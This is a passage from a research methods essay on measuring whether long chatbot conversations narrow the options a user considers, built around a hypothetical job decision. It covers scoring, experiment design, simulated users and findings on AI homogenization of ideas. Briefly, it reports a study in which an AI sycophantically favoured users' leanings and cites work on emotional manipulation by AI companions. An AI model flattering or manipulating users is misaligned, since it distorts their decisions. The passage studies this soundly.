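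They propose that any such measure should rise whenever two items move apart, rate a new item above a duplicate, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but these take far too long to compute for large collections. One looks for the most spread-out subset of each size, which is easy with five options because they have only 26 subsets of two or more. However, the requirements apply to sets of a fixed size, whereas narrowing usually changes the size. For now, the Vendi score is a reasonable check on the effective number, provided the study reports the similarities it used.

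### When the scores disagree

Suppose one conversation leaves Ruth with five versions of accepting the offer: with a later start, a day a week at home, her moving costs paid, a four-day week, or a higher grade. Another leaves her with three options: accept as offered, ask for a raise in Leeds, or look for a third post. In both cases she divides her attention equally among the options. Any two of the five versions have a similarity of 0.9, and any two of the three options have a similarity of 0.2.

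| Score | Five versions of accepting | Three different courses |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 5 | 3 |
| Coverage of five categories | 20% | 60% |
| Effective number | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Vendi score | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The first conversation scores better on the count and the effective number, and the second scores better on the other three measures. Which result matters depends on what Ruth still has to decide. If she had good reasons to settle on moving, she needs the five sets of terms for the negotiation. If she didn't, the conversation answered her main question, whether to move, without her noticing.

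Scores can disagree equally sharply on real data, so an analyst's conclusion can depend on which one they use. Van Dam scored the diversity of American industries using census samples from 1850 to 2010. The number of industries stayed between about 120 and 140, apart from one dip that probably reflects faulty data. The effective number rose from 10 to about 80 by 1960, then fell back. A third score, which discounted industries that employ people in the same occupations, declined from about 10 in 1900 to 4.

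Researchers should therefore choose the main score before they see any data. For conversations about decisions, the effective number based on attention is a good choice, reported together with coverage so that researchers don't miss the case of the five acceptances.

### Keeping framings and counterarguments separate

Framings need their own score, because a person can have many options within a single framing, as Siebert did with his dozens of cars. A framing should count if the user has asked a question or weighed an option within it. Most people will have only one or two framings, so an effective number adds little. The share of the user's messages in the main framing and the number of options in each framing are more informative.

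The basic score for counterarguments is the number of distinct reasons against the option the person currently favours. This score can mislead when someone changes sides. Suppose Ruth first leans towards declining the job, with two reasons to accept and five to decline. After the chat, she leans towards accepting and has three reasons to decline. Her score has risen from two to three, even though she has lost two of her five reasons against taking the job. The researcher should keep the lists of reasons for and against from before and after the chat, and report how each changed alongside the score.

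Options, framings and counterarguments are better scored separately than added into one index of breadth, because changes in them can cancel out. For example, someone might start with four options, two framings and four counterarguments, and end with seven options, two framings and one counterargument. The total is ten both times, even though this person has thought of many more ways to act and has almost stopped questioning the favourite, which is a serious change. Weighting the parts only alters which changes cancel out, whereas three separate results avoid the problem and take up little more space in a table.

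### Plotting breadth turn by turn

Scores from before and after the chat can't show when breadth fell. For that, the researcher can plot the items that are live at each of the user's messages, with one line each for options, framings and counterarguments. Ruth's coded excerpt gives these values:

| Ruth's message | Live options | Framings in use | Reasons against accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
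| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 1 | 1 (her mother) |
| 7 | 2–3 | 1 | 0–1 (her mother?) |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1–2 (rent, her mother?) |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 (rent) |

The ranges arise because an item counts as dropped only after Ruth sends three messages without mentioning it. She last mentioned the later start in message 3, so it counts as dropped at message 9, but nobody can tell whether she was still considering it at messages 5 and 7. A shaded band on the plot would show this uncertainty, which a single line would hide.

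Labels on the plot also help. Ruth has one reason against accepting at message 5, which she raised herself, and a different one at message 11, which came from the chatbot. A line without labels would show one reason at both points, suggesting that she still had her original objection.

An early rise in the number of options is hard to interpret. Ruth's count goes from three to four between messages 1 and 3, but she had thought of the fourth option, working from home, before she opened the chat. People reveal their options gradually, so most users' counts will probably rise at first whatever the chatbot does. Her list from before the chat is a better starting point.

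In long conversations, the researcher can also plot the effective number over a moving window, such as the user's last ten messages, with *p* as each option's share of the user's words in that window. Conversations differ in length, so averaging these curves message by message mixes the start of long conversations with the end of short ones. It is better to align the curves on an event, such as the first table of pros and cons, and compare the messages just before and after it.

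### Testing whether the narrowing was warranted

A score can show that Ruth lost three options but not whether she was right to drop them. To find out whether she still accepts the reasons for dropping them, the researcher shows her the options again a few days later, after she has written a fresh list of her own, and asks three questions about each one:

1. "Is this still relevant to your decision?"
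2. "How important is it that you consider this before you decide?" (from 1, not at all, to 9, extremely)
3. "Why did you stop considering it?" Possible answers include "I had forgotten about it" and "I never stopped."

If the transcript contains a reason, the researcher shows it to her and asks whether she still accepts it. This has to come after the third question, or she may answer that question by just repeating the reason.

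The study of students' objectives by Bond and colleagues is a good model for timing and controls. They waited about a week in one experiment and five days in another before asking students to rank or rate items, so that students would be less likely to remember which ones were their own. Otherwise, students might have overrated their own ideas to look competent, or overrated the ones they had missed because there were so many. The five-day experiment also included a baseline item, a reasonable objective that only five students had ticked. Students rated it 4.7 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.8 for the objectives they had missed.

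Controls like this are essential because people agree to more options when they see a list. In *Measuring Consideration Sets through Recall or Recognition*, Nordfält, Hjalmarsson and colleagues surveyed 670 households and found that people had larger consideration sets when they recognised brands than when they recalled them. Ruth should therefore see her dropped options mixed with plausible ones that never came up. If people want back 50% of their dropped options but would also take up 45% of the new ones, the conversation has probably removed little that matters to them.

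Her answers, together with the transcript, sort each loss into one of four groups.

| How the option was lost | Her view on seeing it again | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She ruled it out for a reason | She still accepts the reason | Warranted |
| She ruled it out for a reason | She rejects the reason or learns that it was false | Unwarranted |
| It faded without a reason | She can now give a reason to leave it out | Harmless, but by luck |
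| It faded without a reason | She wants it back | Unwarranted |

Options that faded deserve their own rows because people can stop considering something without thinking any less of it. Nedungadi (1990), in *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, describes two experiments that changed how easily brands came to mind and measured the effects on recall, consideration and choice. The results suggested that memory influenced choice separately from how people evaluated the brands. For people who also rated their options before the chat, a further check is to compare those ratings with their current ones. If Ruth rated the later start 8 before the chat and still does, she probably forgot it. A fall from 8 to 3 suggests that she turned against it, even if she never typed a reason.

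In the original version of her story, Ruth lost three options. Four days later, she says that she had forgotten about the later start, rates it 8 and wants it back. She remembers the raise but leaves it out, because her manager has just had to cancel a colleague's. She still believes that pharmacists can't work from home, until the researcher shows her the Edinburgh hospital's policy, which allows one day a week for paperwork. She then wants that option back too. The share of her losses that were unwarranted is

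$$U = \frac{\text{dropped options she wants back}}{\text{dropped options}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A study should also report the highest importance rating among the options people want back, since losing one option rated 8 may matter more than losing three rated 2. The researcher should check factual reasons wherever possible. Without such a check, Ruth would have gone on accepting a false reason, and the test would have classified that loss as warranted.

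The test belongs at the end of the follow-up, with the master lists. It also benefits Ruth, because she has not yet replied to the hospital.

### Whose standard of good deciding

One objection is that the researcher is imposing a standard. Ruth asked for help with a decision and got it. She might be happy with two options, and an outsider who calls her thinking narrow seems to be telling her how to run her life.

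The test counts the loss of an option as unwarranted only if the user wants the option back. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends a similar standard for nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. A nudge meant to help people should make them better off in their own judgement. This standard is easy to apply to someone who already wanted the result, such as a patient who is glad to get text reminders to take his medicine.

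Sunstein also describes cases where the standard gives no clear answer. Thomas is unsure about an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses what he stands to lose without it, so he has the operation and is content. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he stood to lose by having it, Thomas would have refused and been equally content. He would approve of the result afterwards in either case.

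The same could happen to Ruth. If an hour of talk about salaries has taught her to see the offer as a question of money, she may find the later start unimportant for that reason when she considers it four days afterwards. Sugden (2017) makes this point in a reply to Sunstein, which Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Sugden doubts that the doctor has changed Thomas's preferences. Thomas thinks he is deciding correctly because he still sees the options within the frame his doctor gave him.

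A researcher can test for this in the follow-up by reminding a random half of the participants of the question they took into the chat ("Should I take this job?") and giving the other half a broader one ("How could I get more interesting work without uprooting my son?") before showing anyone the dropped options. If 20% of the first group want the later start back and 60% of the second group do, their later judgement depends heavily on the framing and can't settle whether the loss was warranted. The study should then report that the answer is unclear. Ruth's ratings from before the chat also help, because a verdict is most secure when her judgements before and after the conversation agree.

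For cases like Thomas's, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people actively choose. Researchers could ask people who accepted or declined similar jobs a year ago which options they were glad to have considered. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* goes further and argues that some rules of thumb about good choices apply broadly, though not to everyone. One might be to ask for the terms you want before turning a job down. Researchers could use such rules to identify a loss that Ruth can't see, but doing so brings back the outside standard that the objection was about, so they should report those results separately.

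Ruth's own judgement is therefore better evidence of harm than of its absence. If she says she wants an option back after a conversation led her away from it, she probably means it. She may also be right when she is content without it, but she may still be seeing the decision as the chatbot framed it.

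## Designing a comparison that isolates the conversation's effect

Ruth's effective number of options fell from 4.7 to 2.2 during an hour with the chatbot, but she might have dropped some options anyway. To measure the conversation's effect, a researcher has to know how much people like her narrow their options without it.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose a researcher recruits several hundred people with job offers like Ruth's and assigns each of them at random to spend an hour either talking to a chatbot or thinking alone. Both groups start with 4.7 effective options on average. The AI users end with 2.2, and the people who thought alone end with 3.9 (all made-up numbers). The estimated effect of the conversation is the difference between the two changes:

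$$(2.2 - 4.7) - (3.9 - 4.7) = -2.5 + 0.8 = -1.7$$

The AI users lost 2.5 options but would probably have lost 0.8 anyway, so the conversation accounts for a loss of about 1.7. This is an average and may not hold for Ruth.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) made the same comparison with real data. They asked Americans to rate their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI. Belief fell by 14.6 points when the AI argued against the theory, and by 1.4 points when it discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A simple before-and-after comparison would have come close to the right answer here. It would be less accurate for people considering a job offer, because people making a decision are trying to drop options whether or not they use a chatbot.

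A control group is necessary because even experts can wrongly predict the direction of a conversation's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people say which way they were leaning on tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or decide without one. The AI raised more arguments for each person's leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the chats to push people further towards their leanings, but on average the chats pulled them away.

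The difference in scores between people who talk with an AI and people who think alone isolates the conversation's effect only under several assumptions. People must be randomly assigned to a group rather than choose one, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. The people thinking alone must not use AI, and no one's session should influence anyone else's. Both groups must answer the same questions after the same amount of time. The score must also measure the same thing in both groups, which it won't if AI users can copy the chatbot's list while the others write from memory.

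Dropout can also bias the comparison if different kinds of people leave each group. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of the dialogue group and 2.4% of the control group left without giving a final rating. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged, the estimated effect was still 12.5 points.

With random assignment, the final scores alone give a fair estimate (3.9 − 2.2 = 1.7). Adjusting the final scores for starting scores makes the estimate more precise, and the researcher should do this instead of analysing each person's change. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that changes always correlate with starting scores, usually negatively. People who start with the most options therefore tend to lose the most, and if chance puts more of them in the AI group, the chatbot will look worse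 than it is.

### Choosing the comparison group

The choice of comparison group depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Comparison group | What the difference from a long AI chat estimates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | The whole effect of talking to the AI | Information, dialogue, mental effort and the AI's wording |
| Searching the web | What a conversation adds to looking things up | Dialogue and the AI's selection of facts |
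| Talking to a person | The effect of having an AI as the partner | Knowledge, amount of text and beliefs about the partner |
| Reading a fixed AI text | What dialogue adds to the AI's information | Back-and-forth, tailoring and any extra content |
| A short AI chat | The effect of more turns | Extra turns and the extra information in them |

If Ruth would otherwise have spent the evening reading job forums, web search is the most realistic comparison for her. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers can ask them what they would have done without AI.

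It is hard to make a fair comparison between talking to an AI and talking to a person, though that comparison seems natural. In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and human advisers wrote 64.5, although the human conversations lasted about a minute longer. The researchers had promised participants that there was no deception, yet only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to one. If the two groups' donations had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the type of adviser, the amount of text or participants' doubts about who was advising them.

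The effect of a fixed text may depend on how well it fits the reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a static 200-word message with one model and 52% with another. Costello and colleagues found a smaller advantage. A single message tailored to the person's own reasons kept about 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the data were compatible with 58% to 101%. Tailoring may explain part of the difference between the studies. For a job offer, the fixed text could be one long reply to Ruth's first message, so that it fits her circumstances but she can't answer it.

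The AI and non-AI groups in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) differed in two ways, so the researchers acknowledge that comparing them could not separate the effect of an AI partner from that of a dialogue over several turns. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) avoids this problem by crossing the two factors. Its four groups of 50 people received either fixed texts or live discussion, from either a person or a bot, so researchers can compare the partners within each format and the formats for each partner.

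### Assigning length at random

To find out whether extended conversations narrow options, a researcher has to randomly assign how long people talk. Comparing people who chose how long to talk can be badly misleading. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's options. Half its users have nearly decided, so they stop after five messages and have 1.5 effective options. The other half are torn, so they send 40 messages and end with 4. Long conversations will seem to preserve options. They can just as easily seem to narrow them, because people who have already decided may keep talking to plan how to carry out their decision.

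Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week study of 981 people using ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the topic and the type of chatbot and asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, but daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Participants who chatted more were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start. Longer chats may have made them lonelier, or people having a bad month may have chatted more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

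*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes an experiment in which 1,160 people were randomly assigned to talk to an AI companion for either 5 or 15 minutes. Participants learned their session length only after enrolling, so nobody could sign up because the session was short, and the longer session paid twice as much. Session length had no detectable effect on how long people stayed after saying goodbye. That outcome has little to do with the options a user considers, and 15 minutes is short compared with Ruth's hour, but the procedure would suit a study of narrowing.

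A study could randomly assign one group to send 40 messages and another to send 10. Both groups should have an hour to decide, and the short-chat group should spend the rest of that hour thinking alone. Some people in the long-chat group will run out of things to say and may stop early. The analysis should still count them in that group, because moving them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

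People's preferences can also change the effect. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people choose between a human and an AI partner for a talk about an emotional experience, then assigned the partner at random. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. An average across everyone assigned to a long chat might likewise misrepresent the effect on people who seek one out. Researchers can check for this by asking participants, before telling them their group, which length they would prefer.

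### Mental load and other explanations

A long chat can be tiring, and tired people may decide differently regardless of what the chatbot writes. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this with 1,100 people in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. Participants first talked to a chatbot about an everyday subject such as music. In the simple version, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop. In the complex version, they compared musicians who were described relative to one another. For example, the second artist played twice as many shows as the first. They also had to remember the details of a fourth musician.

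Everyone then made an unrelated choice, such as between teaching jobs at two colleges. To test for status quo bias, the tendency to stick with how things are, the chatbot presented one option to some participants as the existing arrangement. Average ratings of mental demand were much higher after the complex dialogue (3.28) than after the simple one (1.97), but the bias did not reliably differ. For example, presenting one way of splitting a road-safety budget as the current one raised the share of participants choosing it from 14% to 51% after the simple dialogue, and from 16% to 47% after the complex one.

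The evidence that mental load can alter choices comes from Pilli and Nallur's second paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026). It added 548 people and three problems that tested whether the way a choice is presented affects what people choose. The complex dialogue strengthened this effect in two of them. The effect size rose from 0.21 to 0.73 in a choice between two plans, one riskier than the other, and from 0.23 to 0.57 in a choice between public transport and a car, where some people also read about sustainability. The third problem, about restaurants, showed no reliable change. Every problem had only two alternatives, so neither paper shows that load reduces the number of options people consider.

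Whether mental load is a confound depends on the claim being tested. If a tiring chat makes Ruth forget the later start, the chat still caused the loss, and the comparison with thinking alone should include it. But the researcher couldn't attribute that loss to the chatbot's framing. To separate the effects of load and framing, another group could have an equally demanding chat about music before thinking alone about the job. Adjusting the main result for people's ratings of mental demand would be a mistake, because the conversation affects those ratings.

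Fatigue can also shorten a list without changing what someone is considering. To check, the researcher can ask everyone to list solutions to an unrelated problem, such as a parking shortage, right after listing their own options. If AI users also list fewer parking solutions than the other participants, they may just be tired of typing.

Information from a conversation can give people good reasons to drop options. Giving every group the same fact sheet on rents, schools and usual contract terms reduces the difference in what they know. Costello and colleagues instead told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, and belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. A study of options could similarly include a chatbot that asks questions but supplies no facts.

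Some people will have nearly decided before the study starts. A person with 1.2 effective options can hardly narrow further, so a sample full of such people would hide a real effect. The researcher can ask everyone how close they are to deciding, from 0 to 10, and randomise separately among those who are near a decision and those who are not.

Exclusions should rely on information collected before assignment where possible. Pilli and Nallur removed 63 of their original 1,256 participants for using outside tools, and *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* removed 27% of completed submissions from the first session after quality checks. If careless answers are more common after a long chat, removing them leaves groups that are no longer comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the result with exclusions alongside.

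### How many people the study needs

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group when the analysis adjusts for starting scores:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, σ is the standard deviation (how much people's final scores vary), and ρ is the correlation between starting and final scores. The two *z* values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real effect. Without starting scores, the last factor disappears.

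Suppose a loss of 0.5 effective options is the smallest that matters and σ is 1.5. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. A comparison of final scores then needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.5^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 142 \text{ people per group}$$

Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, show that the answer also depends on how the researcher uses the starting scores. For the example above, the numbers per group are:

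| Correlation ρ | Final scores only | Change from start | Final scores adjusted for start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 142 | 198 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 142 | 106 |
| 0.7 | 142 | 85 | 73 |

Adjustment needs the fewest people in every row, while analysing change can need more people than ignoring the starting scores. Assuming a high correlation would be risky. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 for political opinions among people who had no conversation with an AI, which would reduce the requirement here to 17 per group. Opinions are much more stable than the options of someone in the middle of a decision, so 0.3 to 0.5 is a more cautious guess.

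The standard deviation is also a guess, and the required sample size depends on it. If it is 2 instead of 1.5, a comparison of final scores needs 252 people per group. A pilot with about 30 people would give a rough estimate. A study planned to detect a large loss of 1.7 would need only 13 people per group, but it would usually miss a loss of 0.5.

### Preregistration, delay and repeated sessions

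A preregistration is a dated public plan that researchers file before collecting data. It should name the main score, the main comparison, the time of measurement and the rules for exclusions. A team with five breadth scores, two follow-up times and two comparison groups can run 20 tests. If the tests were independent and the chatbot had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level would be 64%.

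The four-day follow-up can show whether lost options come back. A longer delay, such as the 14 to 16 days in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), would run past Ruth's deadline. Six participants in that study had left by then, and 47 remained. The control group also has to answer at each follow-up, because its members are still deciding. As the deadline approaches, everyone's score moves towards 1 and the gap between the groups closes, so a small gap on the ninth day wouldn't show that the AI users had recovered their options.

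One session also can't show whether regular use changes how people think. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants talked to an AI at the start of the study and again two and four weeks later. A similar study of the options people consider would need a new decision for each session, since most people decide on a job offer only once. Participants should stay in the same group throughout and make the last decision without AI. If the regular AI users then list fewer options than the others, AI use may have narrowed the options they consider even when they decide without it.

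For small decisions, each person can serve as their own comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants each completed ten tasks, with a random draw deciding for each task whether they would chat. This design needs fewer participants, but anything people learn from one chat may affect how they do later tasks alone.

### What simulated users can show

Researchers can also have one language model play the user while another gives advice. They can test a thousand versions of Ruth overnight and find which chatbots never mention a later start or keep accepting a yes-or-no framing. But the simulated Ruth has no real job offer to consider, so a shorter list from her can't show that a person's options narrowed.

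Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely pushed back when the AI made a mistake. The best scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

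Language models also make errors when simulating how people change their minds. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched 391 people one-to-one with simulations that read the same online comments. The simulations changed their views more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. When given each person's real starting view, five of the six main models showed no overall bias in one direction, but none could produce realistic starting views themselves. A simulation of narrowing would therefore need to start with the options real people were considering.

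Pilli and Nallur report better results, with models reproducing the biases they had found in people. But those biases are well known, and a model could have learned them from its training data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison across 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulated study could easily find narrowing that doesn't occur in people. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploring ideas, but not as a replacement for people when testing a hypothesis.

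### A minimal protocol

The following study needs one chatbot, an online survey and about 500 participants. A team that can run only two groups should leave out the short chat and make no claims about the effect of conversation length.

1. Recruit people who face the same kind of real decision, such as a job offer in another city, and have at least ten days left. Ask how close they are to deciding and exclude anyone who has already decided.
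2. Preregister the effective number of options four days after the session as the main score, long chat against thinking alone as the main comparison, and 0.5 options as the smallest loss that matters.
3. Randomly assign 168 people to each of three groups, which leaves about 142 if 15% drop out. One group sends the chatbot 40 messages, one sends 10 and then thinks alone, and one thinks alone throughout. Every session lasts an hour and pays the same.
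4. Before the session, ask a random half of each group to list their options and divide 100 points among them according to how much thought each is getting. The other half goes straight to the session, to show whether asking changes the result.
5. Give everyone the same fact sheet. Use the same model and settings for every chat, save the transcripts, and ask everyone afterwards about any other use of AI.
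6. Close the chat, then have everyone list their options and divide the points. Add the unrelated listing task and a question about mental effort.
7. Repeat the option questions four days later. Only then show people the master list and the options they dropped, and ask which they want back.
8. Have coders who don't know the groups merge paraphrases and sort the options into categories. Calculate each person's effective number and coverage.
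9. Compare the average final scores of the groups as originally assigned, with a 95% confidence interval. Repeat the comparison among the people who received no questions beforehand.

The result counts as narrowing if the whole interval contains only losses. The team can conclude that there was no meaningful narrowing if the interval excludes losses of 0.5 or more. Under the earlier assumptions, the interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate. An estimated loss of 0.1 would give an interval from a gain of 0.25 to a loss of 0.45, which counts as no meaningful narrowing. An estimated loss of 0.3 would leave the question open, because the interval would include both zero and losses as large as 0.65.

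A result that is "not significant" is, by itself, weak evidence of no effect. In the donation experiment, the difference between AI advice and no advice was not significant, but the data were only 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, several changes to the AI made no detectable difference, but the study was likely to detect only changes larger than half the original effect.

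The conclusion also covers only what the team measured. AI users might keep as many options as people who thought alone but want to restore far more of the ones they dropped. In that case, the chatbot has probably replaced some of their own options with others that matter less to them.

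## What experiments on AI-assisted ideas, writing and choices have found

Most experiments on AI and variety measure homogenization, or how similar different people's work is when they use AI. Researchers ask people for a short story, a toy or a new use for a tyre, turn each answer into an embedding, and check whether AI users' answers are closer together than other people's. Only a few experiments also measure how varied one person's ideas or choices are, which is closer to what happened to Ruth.

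*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found that using AI made different people's work more alike. The effect was small on average but statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it. It was stronger in tasks that restricted what people could sensibly write about than in tasks with almost no restrictions.

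### Early experiments on stories and ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable the story seemed, by 9.0%.

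The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points when writers could get one AI idea and by 0.7 points when they could get five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that all the AI ideas came from identical prompts, which may explain part of the effect. It reports that ideas from varied AI personas can maintain a group's diversity.

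Doshi and Hauser measured how much stories varied between writers. Each writer produced only one story, so we can't tell whether AI left any of them with fewer story ideas in mind. The experiment does show that AI ideas influenced individual writers, whose stories were about 5% more similar to an AI idea than unaided stories were. If the same is true of options, a chatbot's first suggestion could affect what Ruth considers next, but she might add it to her own ideas rather than replace them with it.

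*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) reports a 36-person experiment comparing ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards meant to stimulate new ideas. It measured how much ideas varied between users and within each user's own set. Anderson and colleagues expected ChatGPT to make different users' ideas more alike, and thought it might also broaden each user's own range. Different users' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, but each user's own ideas were similarly varied with either tool. ChatGPT users also listed more ideas, as Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, so their lists were longer but not noticeably broader.

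This is the early result most relevant to Ruth, and it gives no sign that ChatGPT narrowed anyone's ideas. But the experiment compared ChatGPT with another tool for finding ideas, so we can't tell how either group would have done unaided. It also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether AI help affects people after they stop using it. They ran two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. In one, people spent two minutes listing creative uses for each of three everyday objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies from it, and some had no help. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for another object without AI help.

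Seeing strategies or ready-made ideas did not make people's later ideas more numerous or more original. People who had seen the strategies gave more similar ideas than those who had worked alone throughout, while people who had seen ready-made ideas showed no detectable difference. The researchers measured diversity within each person's ideas and across the group, and interpreted the result as homogenization. Gettys had found that general strategies helped the Oklahoma students think of more parking solutions than concrete examples did. The two findings are compatible because a strategy can help each person find more ideas while leading many people to similar ones.

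### When everyone asks the same model

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung in which participants did tasks such as thinking of a gift or repurposing a household item, with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. All the ideas in the human comparison group were unique.

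Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* suggests that the task may have left little room for variety in any group. Web searches did not have the same effect. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined web searches with their own ideas produced the most unique concepts.

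The ChatGPT ideas were individually good. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues recalculated Lee and Chung's results, which showed creativity gains of 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations over the comparison groups. Each participant submitted only one idea. Someone who submitted a Build-a-Breeze Castle may have considered and rejected several other toys, so the 94% measures overlap across people, not how many toys each person considered.

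People also contributed to the overlap by typing similar prompts. Meincke explains that each time a model is given the same prompt, it draws its answer from the same distribution. Thousands of people who ask "Should I take this job?" could therefore get much the same advice, while someone who mentions a son with exams in June might get something different.

#### One long list or a hundred short chats

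Terwiesch and colleagues pooled five datasets from four studies to compare collections of ideas from people and from models. In all five, the models' ideas were more similar to one another than the people's were. The largest dataset held 1,781 responses from 151 adults and 1,710 from GPT-4. The average similarity between two responses, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.11 for people and 0.27 for the model. The smallest gap was between students, at 0.17, and the older GPT-3, at 0.19. Across all five datasets, the estimated difference in similarity was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14).

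This also measures spread across people, because each human collection came from a crowd. In the GPT-3 dataset, 42 students wrote the 774 human ideas, and one person could hardly match their combined range. The model's list could be narrower than a crowd's and still be broader than one Ruth would write alone.

Another of their tests shows that the variety of a model's ideas can depend on how people use it. They had GPT-4o suggest new products for college students, and scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas. A random sample of ideas scored 0.68 when each session produced a long list, but the score fell to 0.45 when each session produced a single idea. The model probably avoided repeating ideas it had already listed, which it couldn't do in a fresh session. A hundred people who each ask for one idea may therefore get much less variety than one person who asks for a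 hundred.

Newer models did better, though not consistently. The students' own product ideas scored 0.77. The original GPT-4 scored about 0.58, while GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0.75 or slightly higher. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models was statistically indistinguishable from the students' ideas. But o3-mini, one of the later models, scored only 0.50 because it kept suggesting desk organizers. All of these models had come out by February 2025, so we can't tell from these scores how today's models would do.

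The less varied ideas were often more appealing. GPT-4 came up with 35 of the 40 products that people were most willing to buy, and the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted the product. A set of ideas can therefore become less varied while its best ideas improve, just as a person's shorter list of options can contain the better choice.

### Where the person's input enters

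The effect also depends on what people contribute and when. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. AI ideas made the metaphors less diverse as a group, while refinement preserved their diversity. However, readers generally gave individual writers higher ratings when AI supplied the ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that a group's ideas will be more diverse when the AI asks questions and people do the main creative work than when the AI leads.

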